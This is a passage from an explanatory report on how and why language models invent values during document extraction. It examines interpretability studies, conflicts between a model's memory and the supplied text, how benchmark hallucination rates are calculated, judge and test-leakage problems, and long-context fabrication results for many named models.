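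They also trained a classifier to detect wrong answers from the two signals. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, was 0.83 for Llama 2 7B and 0.85 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B (0.5 is chance). The best of six baselines, which used the model's token probabilities or compared texts, reached 0.69 and 0.50. Neither signal on its own exceeded 0.64. For Llama 2, the classifier caught 52% of the wrong answers, and 56% of the answers it flagged were wrong. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 55% and only 40%.

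A larger obstacle to practical use is that both signals depend on the core triples, which Li and colleagues found by working back from the correct answer. A company processing a new invoice doesn't have that answer, so it would need another way to choose the core triples. The reported scores don't show how well the detector would work with triples chosen that way.

### How a familiar name can trigger an answer

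Errors can also arise when the model should have declined to answer. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic investigated this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight model from October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the network in which 30 million "features" replace the neurons of the feed-forward layers. Many features become active in response to a recognizable concept, such as a sport or a famous person. They traced how features influence one another, then tested their explanation by changing the activity of those features in the original model.

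When researchers asked Claude which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied that it could find no record of such a sports figure. The trace showed a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question. Other features, which respond to familiar entities, inhibit this group. Unlike Batkin's name, Michael Jordan's activates the familiarity features, so Claude answers "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated these features for Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

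The same thing can happen without any interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that other people had written, but it declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the familiarity features, which inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the familiarity features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer about Karpathy too. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) calls this kind of error a "misfire". The name is familiar enough to turn off the default refusal, so the model produces something plausible even though it lacks the particular fact.

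These interventions support a causal explanation but leave it incomplete. They had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make Claude decline to answer questions about Michael Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Analyzing even a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours, so the method as they describe it is far from practical for tracing an extraction from a long contract.

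Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar signals in Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B. Strengthening the signal for an unknown entity made Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown people, films, songs and cities, and could also make it decline to answer about a famous basketball player. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. Together with the Claude experiments, these results are good evidence that familiarity affects whether a model answers, but none of the four models tested is a large current model.

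Recognizing a name requires much less learning than knowing facts about the person. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Even in the smallest, internal activity distinguished famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly. Yet the smallest model answered correctly in all five attempts for none of the 42 famous athletes, while the largest did so for 19. In 2,520 answers, many of them about obscure or invented athletes, the models declined only twice and hedged once. This evidence is correlational, but it shows that a model can have a clear internal signal of familiarity and still almost never decline to answer.

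A signal that predicts hallucination may have no effect on it. *H-Neurons* (2025) identifies a small set of neurons whose activity predicts hallucination and reports that amplifying them makes models too ready to comply with requests. But in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026), switching such neurons off in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters changed the hallucination rate by only 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that internal detectors mostly register whether the model is drawing on learned associations, not whether the result is true. An error like the Karpathy one, which rests on a real association with the field, could therefore look like correct recall to such a detector.

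In extraction, a well-known supplier's name might also inhibit the model's tendency to decline, so that it fills in a field the invoice leaves blank. This is an inference from short questions asked without documents, and a schema that explicitly permits null may change the outcome.

### When memory contradicts the document

A different problem arises when the document contains a value for a familiar entity but the model learned another one in training. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) measured how often five large models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, followed a one-sentence document that gave a wrong answer. The 450 test questions were mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film.

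When the contradicting sentence preceded the question, Claude followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Llama 4 Maverick followed it least often, at about 85%. In a second version, the model answered from memory before seeing the contradicting sentence. Claude then followed the document 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. Well-known facts were harder to override. GPT-5.5 adopted the document's answer for 95% of the least popular subjects but only 71% of the most popular ones. When told to use only the document, all five models did so practically every time.

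This experiment tested prompts rather than intervening on the network, but it covered large commercial models. It suggests that a developer should not ask a model what it knows about a supplier and then have it extract the supplier's details in the same conversation. But models may do worse on real documents than these near-perfect results suggest. Each sentence stated its answer outright, and without that sentence the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so they often had no correct memory to overcome.

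Smaller open models answered from memory more often. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", each followed by a question about the same fact. On average, the models gave the memorized answer in 24% of cases, ranging from 7% for company headquarters and founders to 58% for official languages. Some rates were low because small models had never learned the fact. Larger models relied more on memory overall, but later training as an assistant increased this reliance in one model family and reduced it in another, so size alone does not reliably predict it.

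The wording of the prompt mattered even more. In one model, replacing the question with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of memorized answers by 95 percentage points. By contrast, a fluent passage that elaborated on the false claim made all 31 models more likely to follow the document. Fouilhé and colleagues also tracked the two competing answers through the network's layers and found that a clear preference emerged only in the second half, though this evidence is correlational.

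Telling a model to use only the document works less reliably when the answer requires inference. Sun and colleagues found that repeating the passage in the prompt made models rely on it more, but that more forceful wording did not help. When they told the small open model OLMo2 7B that it "MUST strictly and exclusively use" the specified source, its average score across all their tasks fell from about 45 to 31.

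### A contract with an unusual payment term

A model's memory includes expectations about what documents usually contain, as well as facts about the world. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) describes a test in which models guessed hidden terms in contracts. They were almost always right when the term was commercially normal and right about 60% of the time when it was idiosyncratic. Accuracy fell when the researchers withheld the rest of the contract, so the models were also using the surrounding text. The test shows that models have strong expectations about contract terms, although it did not measure extraction.

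Suppose a supply contract gives the buyer 47 days to pay, while most contracts like it in the training data give 30. When the model fills in the schema's field for the number of days, attention heads that copy from the clause might add 6 to the score of "47", while patterns learned in training add 3 to the score of "30". Each token's probability is proportional to e raised to its score, so if the two scores are otherwise equal, "47" is e³, or about 20, times as likely as "30". Ignoring all other tokens, "47" has a probability of 95%, and the model will probably return the correct value.

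Now suppose the clause says only that payment is due "within the Payment Period", which a definition elsewhere sets at 47 days. The model has to connect the two passages, and the document may add less to the score of "47". If it adds only 2, while memory still adds 3 to the score of "30", the probability of "47" drops to 27% and that of "30" rises to 73%. Software that picks the most probable token will then write "30". These scores are made up and a real network is less tidy, but switching off retrieval heads, as in *DeCoRe*, would similarly weaken the document's contribution.

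The resulting error is easy to overlook, because a reviewer who knows the industry will find 30 days unremarkable.

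## How one model can have very different hallucination rates

Published hallucination rates for leading models range from less than 1% to almost 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences between the tests. Some supply a document while others rely on the model's memory, and they divide the number of errors by different totals. Depending on the total, the same answers can give a rate of 37% or 86%, so a rate means little to someone choosing a model for extraction unless they know how it was calculated.

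### The questions and grades in AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience. Its original 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then removed or rewrote those that were ambiguous or depended on the wording of one source. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was difficult.

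The model receives no document and no search tool, so it must answer from memory. It is told to give only the answer, and that admitting ignorance is better than answering incorrectly. A second language model, the judge, compares each reply with a reference answer and assigns one of four grades. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it is not certain, the judge grades the question as not attempted.

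If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the three main measures are:

- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The net score is the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues recommend, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. The hallucination rate has a different denominator, which leaves out every question the model answered correctly, so it estimates how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. Artificial Analysis' current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives the same formula for the hallucination rate.

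### What a rate of 86% means

In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, the highest accuracy the company had recorded. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026), the model's hallucination rate was 86%. Out of every 100 questions, it failed to answer 43 correctly. It answered 37 of those 43 wrongly (86%) and partially answered or abstained on the other 6.

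GPT-5.5 was therefore wrong on 37% of all questions. If the other 6 were all abstentions, it was wrong in 37 of the 94 answers it gave, or 39%. These two percentages and the 86% all describe the same replies. The 86% is high because GPT-5.5 rarely declined to answer, even though its instructions encouraged it to. On that last measure, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 36% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 50%.

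Writers often mistake this rate for a share of all answers. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark* divides the model's 86% rate by its 57% accuracy and reports 1.51 false answers for every correct one. But the 86% applies only to the 43% of questions the model didn't answer correctly, so it gave false answers to about 37% of all questions, or about 0.65 for every correct one. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but also reports 54% accuracy and an 88% rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which would add up to 142% of the questions. With the correct denominator, the model was wrong on 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40% of all questions. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives a net score of 14, close to the 13 the article reports.

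Leaving correct answers out of the hallucination rate separates a model's tendency to guess from its knowledge, but it can make a more reliable model look worse. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other 10, so its hallucination rate is 100%. Another model answers 20 correctly, gets 40 wrong and declines the other 40. Its rate is only 50%, even though it gives four times as many wrong answers.

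### Gemini 4 Carbon and the current standings

In November 2026, Voss reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon hallucinated 4.2% of the time on AA-Omniscience, the lowest rate among models with at least 45% accuracy. Artificial Analysis' own *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) instead puts Carbon's rate at 11% with high reasoning effort, and gives a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, an earlier model with 48% accuracy. The 4.2% probably belongs to Argon, though it could come from Carbon at another effort setting. "Of the time" is also misleading, because these rates exclude questions that the model answered correctly.

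These results come from version 1.1 of the test, introduced in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company cut the test to 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. It also replaced the judge, so the new scores can't be compared directly with GPT-5.5's 86%.

The table gives the standings at the start of November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 were run at maximum effort, and the Gemini models at high effort. Opus 5.5's accuracy, Fable 5.1's hallucination rate and the numbers of wrong answers are approximate because they were calculated from the published figures.

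| Model | Correct, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 4% | 46 |

Fable 5.1 and Argon have the same net score, although Fable gives far more correct answers and Argon makes about a tenth as many errors. A company might prefer Fable if it can check every answer, but Argon would be safer otherwise. Newer models have since appeared, and by November 18 GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon held the top three places in Artificial Analysis' overall index of model capability, according to its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

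That index includes accuracy, worth up to 10 points out of 100, and the share of non-correct responses that are not hallucinations, worth up to 5. With this scoring, a model can lose points by answering one more question correctly. If Fable 5.1 replaced one "I don't know" with a right answer, its hallucination rate would rise from 22/32 (69%) to 22/31 (71%). On these rounded figures, its total for the two parts would fall from 8.36 points to 8.35.

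A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate and a net score of zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025, because only three scored above zero. Even the most cautious model they tested attempted 42% of the questions.

### Other tests, other units

SimpleQA also tests short answers from memory and grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. But developers usually report its errors as a share of all questions. Anand, writing for the AI monitoring company AIMon, gives 46% accuracy and a 47% hallucination rate for one version of GPT-5. These add up to 93%, which suggests that the model declined the other 7%. With the AA-Omniscience formula, the same answers would give a hallucination rate of 47/54, or 87%.

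The same formula gives Gemini 3 Pro a hallucination rate of about 97% without the consistency check and about 23% with it, based on its SimpleQA results in the two-answer experiment by Kalai and colleagues. The model had the same knowledge in both cases and differed only in its rule for when to answer.

HalluHard measures hallucination in longer conversations. It begins with 950 seed questions, adds follow-up turns and checks the answers against the sources they cite. A reply can contain many claims, some true and some false, so a single grade per question would leave out most of this detail. The check also finds real sources that don't support the claims attached to them, an error that a short-answer test can't detect. This resembles extracting a correct value but giving the wrong page number, although extraction starts from a document rather than a question.

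Two other tests do supply the document. In FACTS Grounding, from Google DeepMind, a model answers a request using only the text provided. Judge models first reject responses that don't address the request, including evasive ones, and then check whether the document supports the remaining responses. A single unsupported claim fails the whole response. The software company Vectara has models summarize documents and uses its own detection model to find unsupported summaries. It reports refusals separately, as a lower answer rate.

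There are published results for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, on three of these tests. Anand reports the first two, and The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate* reports the third, from Vectara's October 2025 leaderboard.

| Test | Material supplied | What one result covers | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | None | A short answer | 29.9% correct |
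| FACTS Grounding | A document | A full response | About 84% passed |
| Vectara's leaderboard | A document | A summary | 0.7% hallucinated |

The model failed to answer 70% of the questions correctly from memory but added unsupported material to fewer than 1% of its summaries. This is strong evidence that supplying the text matters, although the tests also differ in difficulty. The gap between 16% on FACTS Grounding and 0.7% on the summaries is harder to explain because both tests supply a document. FACTS Grounding has more demanding requests and a different judge, and it counts some responses as failures only because they were unhelpful.

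Ant Group's Finix S1-32B led Vectara's ranking at the time, at 0.6%. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in December 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro led the wider FACTS suite with 68.8%, but that score combines grounding in documents with questions about images, from memory and requiring a search, so it does not imply a 31% failure rate on documents. The suite also includes a "hedging rate", which Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* recommends to journalists who would prefer a cautious model to one that always answers.

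### Mistakes by the judge

All these tests use a language model as a judge, because people can't grade thousands of replies every time a company releases a model. Jackson and colleagues compared several models' grades with those of human graders and chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed most closely with the humans. Version 1.1 uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Even with a reference answer, the boundary between grades can be hard to define. Under the original grading instructions for AA-Omniscience, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference is "100 million", but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference is 28. A height of 1.75 meters is also accepted when the reference is 1.73, although another rule requires numbers to match to the last significant figure. In another example, a model gives a software version as "1.5" instead of "1.5.0". The judge must mark this incorrect,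 so it counts as a hallucination, although most readers would call it incomplete.

The same mistake by a judge affects a cautious model's hallucination rate much more than that of a model that guesses. Suppose that in every 100 questions, the judge wrongly marks 2 right answers as incorrect. GPT-5.5's true figures would then be 35 wrong answers out of 41, and its hallucination rate would fall from 86% to 85%. Gemini 4 Carbon's figures would go from about 4.6 out of 42 to 2.6 out of 40, and its rate would fall from 11% to 6.5%. Jackson and colleagues found almost identical net scores when they ran a sample of models ten times, but repeating the test doesn't reveal errors that the judge makes consistently.

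Judging faithfulness is harder because there is no short reference answer, so the judge must read the document and decide whether it supports each claim. A judge that wrongly flagged one faithful summary in 200 would have added half a percentage point to the hallucination rate of a model at the top of Vectara's 2025 leaderboard, five times the difference between first and second place.

A judge may also favor models from its own family. Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three judges from different developers to reduce this bias in a separate test of office work. AA-Omniscience has a single judge from OpenAI, which probably matters less when the answer is a name or a number. Jackson and colleagues raise a related concern that GPT-5, which wrote the questions, may have worded them in a way that suits OpenAI's models.

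### Questions that leak into training data

If a test's questions and answers end up in a model's training data, the model can memorize them, and its accuracy then no longer reflects what it knows about the subject. SimpleQA is especially vulnerable because all its questions are public. To limit this problem, Jackson and colleagues published only 600 of the 6,000 questions in their test. Artificial Analysis dropped those 600 from version 1.1 of that test and released a new public sample.

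Comparing public and private questions can reveal a leak, because a model that has memorized the public ones should do better on them. When version 1.1 appeared, scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991 across 86 models, and the average difference was 0.2 points. That is good evidence against widespread memorization of the new public questions at the time, but it can't rule out a leak that affected both sets equally.

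A leak can make a model look much more knowledgeable without making it look more cautious. Suppose GPT-5.5 had memorized the answers to 10 of the 43 questions it failed to answer correctly, and that without the leak it would have guessed on those 10 as often as on the other 33. Its accuracy would rise from 57% to 67%, and wrong answers would fall from 37% of all questions to about 28%. Its hallucination rate would stay at 86%, because wrong answers and questions not answered correctly would fall by the same proportion.

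Developers can avoid the problem in extraction tests by generating new documents from known facts. Mantle, a financial software company, does this in its *AWE Benchmark*, which uses synthetic investment letters with an exact answer key.

### Which rate matters for extraction

Tests that supply a document are the closest to extraction, because the model is given the text that contains the answer. Tests of memory can be badly misleading about extraction. For example, someone who saw only Gemini 2.0 Flash's SimpleQA score would wrongly expect it to be very poor at reporting what a document contains.

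But a model writing a summary can leave out anything it is unsure about, while a model extracting a record must enter something, even if only a null, for every field in the schema. Vectara's rate doesn't count missing information, and you can't tell from an average over whole summaries whether a model would invent a purchase-order number. A model with a rate of 0.7% on summaries could still invent values for many of the fields that are blank on an invoice.

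The AA-Omniscience rate depends on memory, but it may still indicate how a model handles blank fields. It measures what a model does when it lacks the right answer, much as the share of blank fields filled with invented values does for an invoice. The two measures differ because every AA-Omniscience question has an answer, and because a document can make it obvious that a value is absent. A high AA-Omniscience rate is a reason to test a model on forms with blank fields, but it can't be used to predict how many values the model will invent.

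A low hallucination rate on factual questions also doesn't guarantee good performance on documents. Gemini 4 Carbon had the second-lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, but on GDP.pdf, which requires detailed answers from long professional documents, it met every criterion in only 28.4% of its attempts. Tasks have about 13 criteria on average, and missing one fails the whole attempt, so most of those failures may not be due to hallucination.

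Artificial Analysis measures the two abilities separately. Its Decision Index, designed for models that choose among fixed options, includes one test on 1,500 résumés, receipts, invoices and research papers, and another adapted from AA-Omniscience. The index combines the two scores but doesn't report how they correlate, so it doesn't show that a model that rarely hallucinates on one test will do well on the other.

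Counting errors in extraction itself gives the most direct evidence. Mantle's benchmark compares each field with its answer key and separates missing values from several kinds of wrong ones, such as a number off by a power of ten. It counts invented list entries and values for fields that the letter doesn't state as hallucinations. These hallucinations don't lower a model's accuracy score, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would miss them. A company can make the same count on a sample of its own documents if some fields are blank and someone has checked that they should be.

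## Long documents: how invention rises with the amount of text

A one-page invoice is perhaps a thousand tokens long. Leading models accept hundreds of thousands, so a company can put an entire archive of leases into one prompt and ask about any of them. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) measures how often models invent answers as the prompt grows toward that size. Roig tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on sets of business documents totaling 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. The study used 172 billion tokens, nearly all of them input, because the models received the whole set again with each question.

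### How RIKER writes documents from known facts

A test of invention needs questions whose answers are definitely absent from the documents. That is hard to establish for 600 real documents, because whoever prepares the answer key may overlook the one that contains an answer, such as the amount of a pet deposit. RIKER, the method Roig described in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2025), starts with the facts instead. A program fills a database with made-up people, companies, properties, dates and amounts, then uses templates to turn it into leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations. The templates vary the tone, the order of the sections and the optional clauses, but the program uses no language model. All the documents share one pool of names, so the agent who closed a lease also appears in the field report about it. In the 2025 version,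 the sets ranged from 110 to 637 documents.

The program generates its questions from the same database. Some ask for a fact in a single document, such as the monthly rent, or for something easily worked out from one, such as the length of a lease from its start and end dates. Others require many documents, such as how many leases a landlord has. The rest are traps, to which the only correct reply is "Unknown", "N/A" or something equivalent. A trap may ask about a person who appears in none of the documents, with a name from the unused part of the pool so that it looks as plausible as the others, or about a field that one document leaves out, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. Ordinary software compares each reply with the database, so the results don't depend on a judge model.

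Roig's fabrication rate is the share of traps to which a model gives a specific answer. The pet-deposit question is much like an invoice field that should stay blank, but the rate combines it with questions about people who don't exist. The model may also have taken its answer from elsewhere in the text, such as the pet deposit in another tenant's lease. Sets in the 2025 version ranged from 10 to 60 leases, so longer prompts contain more real values that a model could misplace. Some of the increase with length may therefore be misattribution.

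### The same eleven models at three lengths

At 32,000 tokens, the best model, Z.ai's GLM 4.5, invented answers to 1.19% of the traps. The median model invented answers to about 25%, and only seven of the 35 models stayed below 10%. At 200,000 tokens, all eleven models that Roig tested were above 10%. These figures use each model's lowest rate across four randomness settings, so a company that hasn't searched for the best setting should expect somewhat higher rates.

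Comparing 1.19% with 10% makes the effect of length look larger than it is, because the two figures come from different models. Roig ran each model only at lengths it natively supports, so the longest test excluded GLM 4.5 and four of the other six models that had stayed below 10%. The table shows the eleven models included in all three tests. Qwen3 235B appears twice because Roig also tested a compressed version, which stores the model's parameters less precisely.

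| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 12.2% | 16.9% | 27.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.8% | 22.1% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3 235B, compressed | 23.3% | 21.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 25.3% | 29.8% | 26.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
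| Qwen3 30B | 36.1% | 35.1% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 40.2% | 43.8% | 47.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44.4% | 52.2% | 52.1% |
| **Average** | **23.6%** | **26.6%** | **39.1%** |

All eleven models invented more answers at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000, although the rate for Qwen3 4B rose by less than one percentage point. The lowest rate in the group went from 7% to 10%, a much smaller change than the one from 1.19% to 10%. Most of the average increase came after 128,000 tokens. The evidence for an increase up to that length is weak, even with more models. Of the 26 models that Roig tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 19 invented more at the longer length and seven invented less, and the average increase was about two percentage points.

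GLM 4.6's rate of invented answers rose from about 7% to about 70%. It also became much worse at finding facts, answering 95% of the questions about stated facts at 32,000 tokens but only 58% at 200,000. On short prompts alone, it would have ranked among the most reliable models in the study. The rise is probably not specific to one set of documents, because GLM 4.6 also went from 10% to 79% in Roig's smaller 2025 study. GLM 4.7's rise was even harder to predict from shorter prompts. It invented fewer answers at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000, then more than four times as many at 200,000. The average for the other nine models rises from 26% to 35%, so the effect doesn't depend on these two, but it is smaller without them.

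Accuracy fell more on questions that require many documents. Qwen3 Coder 480B still answered 82% of single-fact questions at 200,000 tokens, but its accuracy at counting, adding and listing across documents fell from 93% to 61%. Roig reports these errors separately because a wrong total may come from a missed document or bad arithmetic rather than from invention.

### Finding facts and inventing them

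Roig's results show that models that are good at finding stated facts often still invent answers when a fact is missing. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of the questions about stated facts at 32,000 tokens, but it invented answers to 53% of the traps at the setting that gave its best overall accuracy. The next table uses the most favorable setting for each measure separately, which lowers that 53% to just under 50%.

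| Model, at 32,000 tokens | Stated facts answered correctly | Traps answered with an invention |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7% | 1.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.7% | 28.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95.1% | 26.5% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3 4B (original version) | 80.2% | 57.4% |

If these rates carried over to 100 invoices with seven filled fields and three blank ones each, GLM 4.5 Air would get 640 of the 700 existing values right and invent values for 10 of the 300 blank fields. Llama 3.1 70B would get 631 right and invent about 149. The two models would score almost the same on a test without unanswerable questions.

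Model size explains little of the difference. The Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters invented answers to 40%, 50% and 27% of the traps. Roig infers that resistance to invention comes mainly from how a developer trains a model, and points out that models in the same family tend to have similar rates. This is plausible, but Roig did not compare training methods, and rates can differ within a family. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 invented answers to 1% of the traps and the newer GLM 4.7 to 16%.

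### The effect of temperature

The temperature setting controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. The software divides every token's score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. At a temperature of 1, it draws tokens according to the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favor the most likely tokens, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely one. Developers often choose 0 for extraction because they expect randomness to cause errors.

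Whether a lower temperature reduces invention depends on which answer the model gives the highest probability. Suppose a model gives null a probability of 60% for a blank purchase-order field and "PO-4471" a probability of 40%, and treat each as a single token. The software will then write the invented number in 40% of attempts at a temperature of 1, in 27% at 0.4 and in none at 0. If the probabilities are reversed, it will write the invented number in 60%, 73% and 100% of attempts at the same temperatures. A low temperature makes the output more consistent, but not necessarily correct.

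Roig ran every model at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, eight times each. Overall accuracy was highest at 0 in 54 of 90 combinations of model, length and hardware. The rate of invention was lowest at one of the higher temperatures in 48 of the 90, and Roig concludes that a higher temperature reduces invention for most models, but the count doesn't support this. Three of the four settings were above 0, so if temperature had no effect, one of those three would have the lowest rate in about 68 of the 90 combinations. A temperature of 0 therefore had the lowest rate more often than chance would predict. Changing the temperature rarely changed a model's overall accuracy by more than three points, while more than 70 points separated the best model from the worst.

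Temperature had a much clearer effect on another failure, in which some models given long prompts repeated themselves until they reached the output limit. For GLM 4.7 at 200,000 tokens, this happened in 2.59% of replies at a temperature of 0 and in 0.05% at a temperature of 1. For Llama 3.1 8B at 128,000 tokens, the rates were 14% and 2%. At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most probable next token, so it keeps repeating itself once that token continues the repetition. The user gets no usable record, but this is easier to notice than a false one.

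### How stable the rates are

The exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern. In the 2025 study, Qwen3 Next invented answers to 41% of the traps at 32,000 tokens, compared with 7% in the 2026 study. The earlier test had only about eleven traps at that length, which probably explains most of the gap. But in an additional 2025 experiment with four sets of 150 traps, Roig measured 20% for Qwen3 Next and 17% for DeepSeek V3.1. In the 2026 study, both models had rates between 6% and 8% at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Evidently, a different choice of questions can change a model's rate by more than going from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens does on average.

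The software that runs a model may also affect how often it invents answers. DeepSeek V3.1 invented answers to 14% of the traps on one group of machines and 6% on another, and Roig suspects the first group had an older version of the software. Other models' results were similar across chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel.

Template documents also lack the scanning errors, inconsistent layouts and contradictions between sources found in a real archive. Roig describes good performance on them as necessary but not sufficient for good performance on real documents. Messier text would probably make facts harder to find. Its effect on invention is less clear, because the templates produce dozens of nearly identical leases, which may be easier to confuse with one another than a real company's mixed files.

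Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI systems to businesses, and no other group has repeated the study. But the automatic scoring leaves little room for a vendor's preferences to affect the grades. The larger limitation is that Roig tested no closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models, which many companies use for this work.

### Closed and newer models

Closed models seem to invent answers less often than open-weight models. *SAGE-QA* (2026) compares both kinds on 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, which pairs questions with Wikipedia passages about a paragraph long and includes some questions that the passage doesn't answer. Claude answered 8.5% of the unanswerable questions anyway and Google's Gemini 11.3%, while open-weight models without extra training for the task answered 29% to 51%. Roig's median of 25% therefore probably overstates the rate for a leading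 closed model. Even strong models, though, sometimes invent an answer when they have only a paragraph to search.

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, obtained a very different result from Roig's for long prompts. Eliav's program generated a reference book about 8,780 fictional star systems, guilds and creatures. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered questions about extracts of roughly 2,000 to 512,000 tokens, and three smaller models were tested on up to 128,000. Some questions asked for a fact that the book never gives, and no model invented an answer in 5,760 attempts.

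As the text grew, the models also failed by declining to answer more often. Eliav asked questions with a false premise, such as whether a star is 500,000 kilometers wide when the book gives 412,000. Sonnet 5 declined to answer 15% of these at 2,000 tokens and 79% at 512,000. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from declining 0% to declining 90% by 128,000 tokens. Sonnet 5 also missed facts that were in the text, finding between 67% and 87% of them at 512,000 tokens, depending on the book's format. When the text had headings and bullet points, three quarters of its errors were statements that there was not enough information, which would be omissions in an extraction.

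Eliav acknowledges that a model could avoid invention by declining everything, so inventing nothing at the longest lengths doesn't prove that the models checked the text. The results at shorter lengths are more convincing because, up to 64,000 tokens, all five models found at least 98% of the stated facts and still invented nothing.

Even so, Eliav's traps were probably easier than Roig's. Two of the models that never invented an answer were open-weight Qwen models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, whereas the similarly sized Qwen3 32B invented answers to 21% of Roig's traps at 32,000 tokens. Part of that difference may come from the models' ages, and part from the books. Eliav's program gives every star system the same attributes, so an attribute missing for one may be missing for all, leaving no similar value to copy. Roig's documents do contain similar values, such as the pet deposits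 in other leases.

*HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, 2026), from the industry analysis site AIMultiple, tests models on 204 claims about companies' earnings calls, each about a figure that the call never mentions. For example, one claim gives the carbon emissions of the software company DocuSign as 8,700 metric tons. The prompt also contains other documents, many of which discuss similar figures for other companies. The correct response is "not mentioned". A model that answers "false" fails, because that implies the transcript gives a different figure.

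| Model | Tokens in the prompt | Claims failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,000,000 | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,000,000 | 3.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 200,000 | 5.4% |
| GLM 5.1 | 200,000 | 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 850,000 | 18.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,000,000 | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 32.8% |
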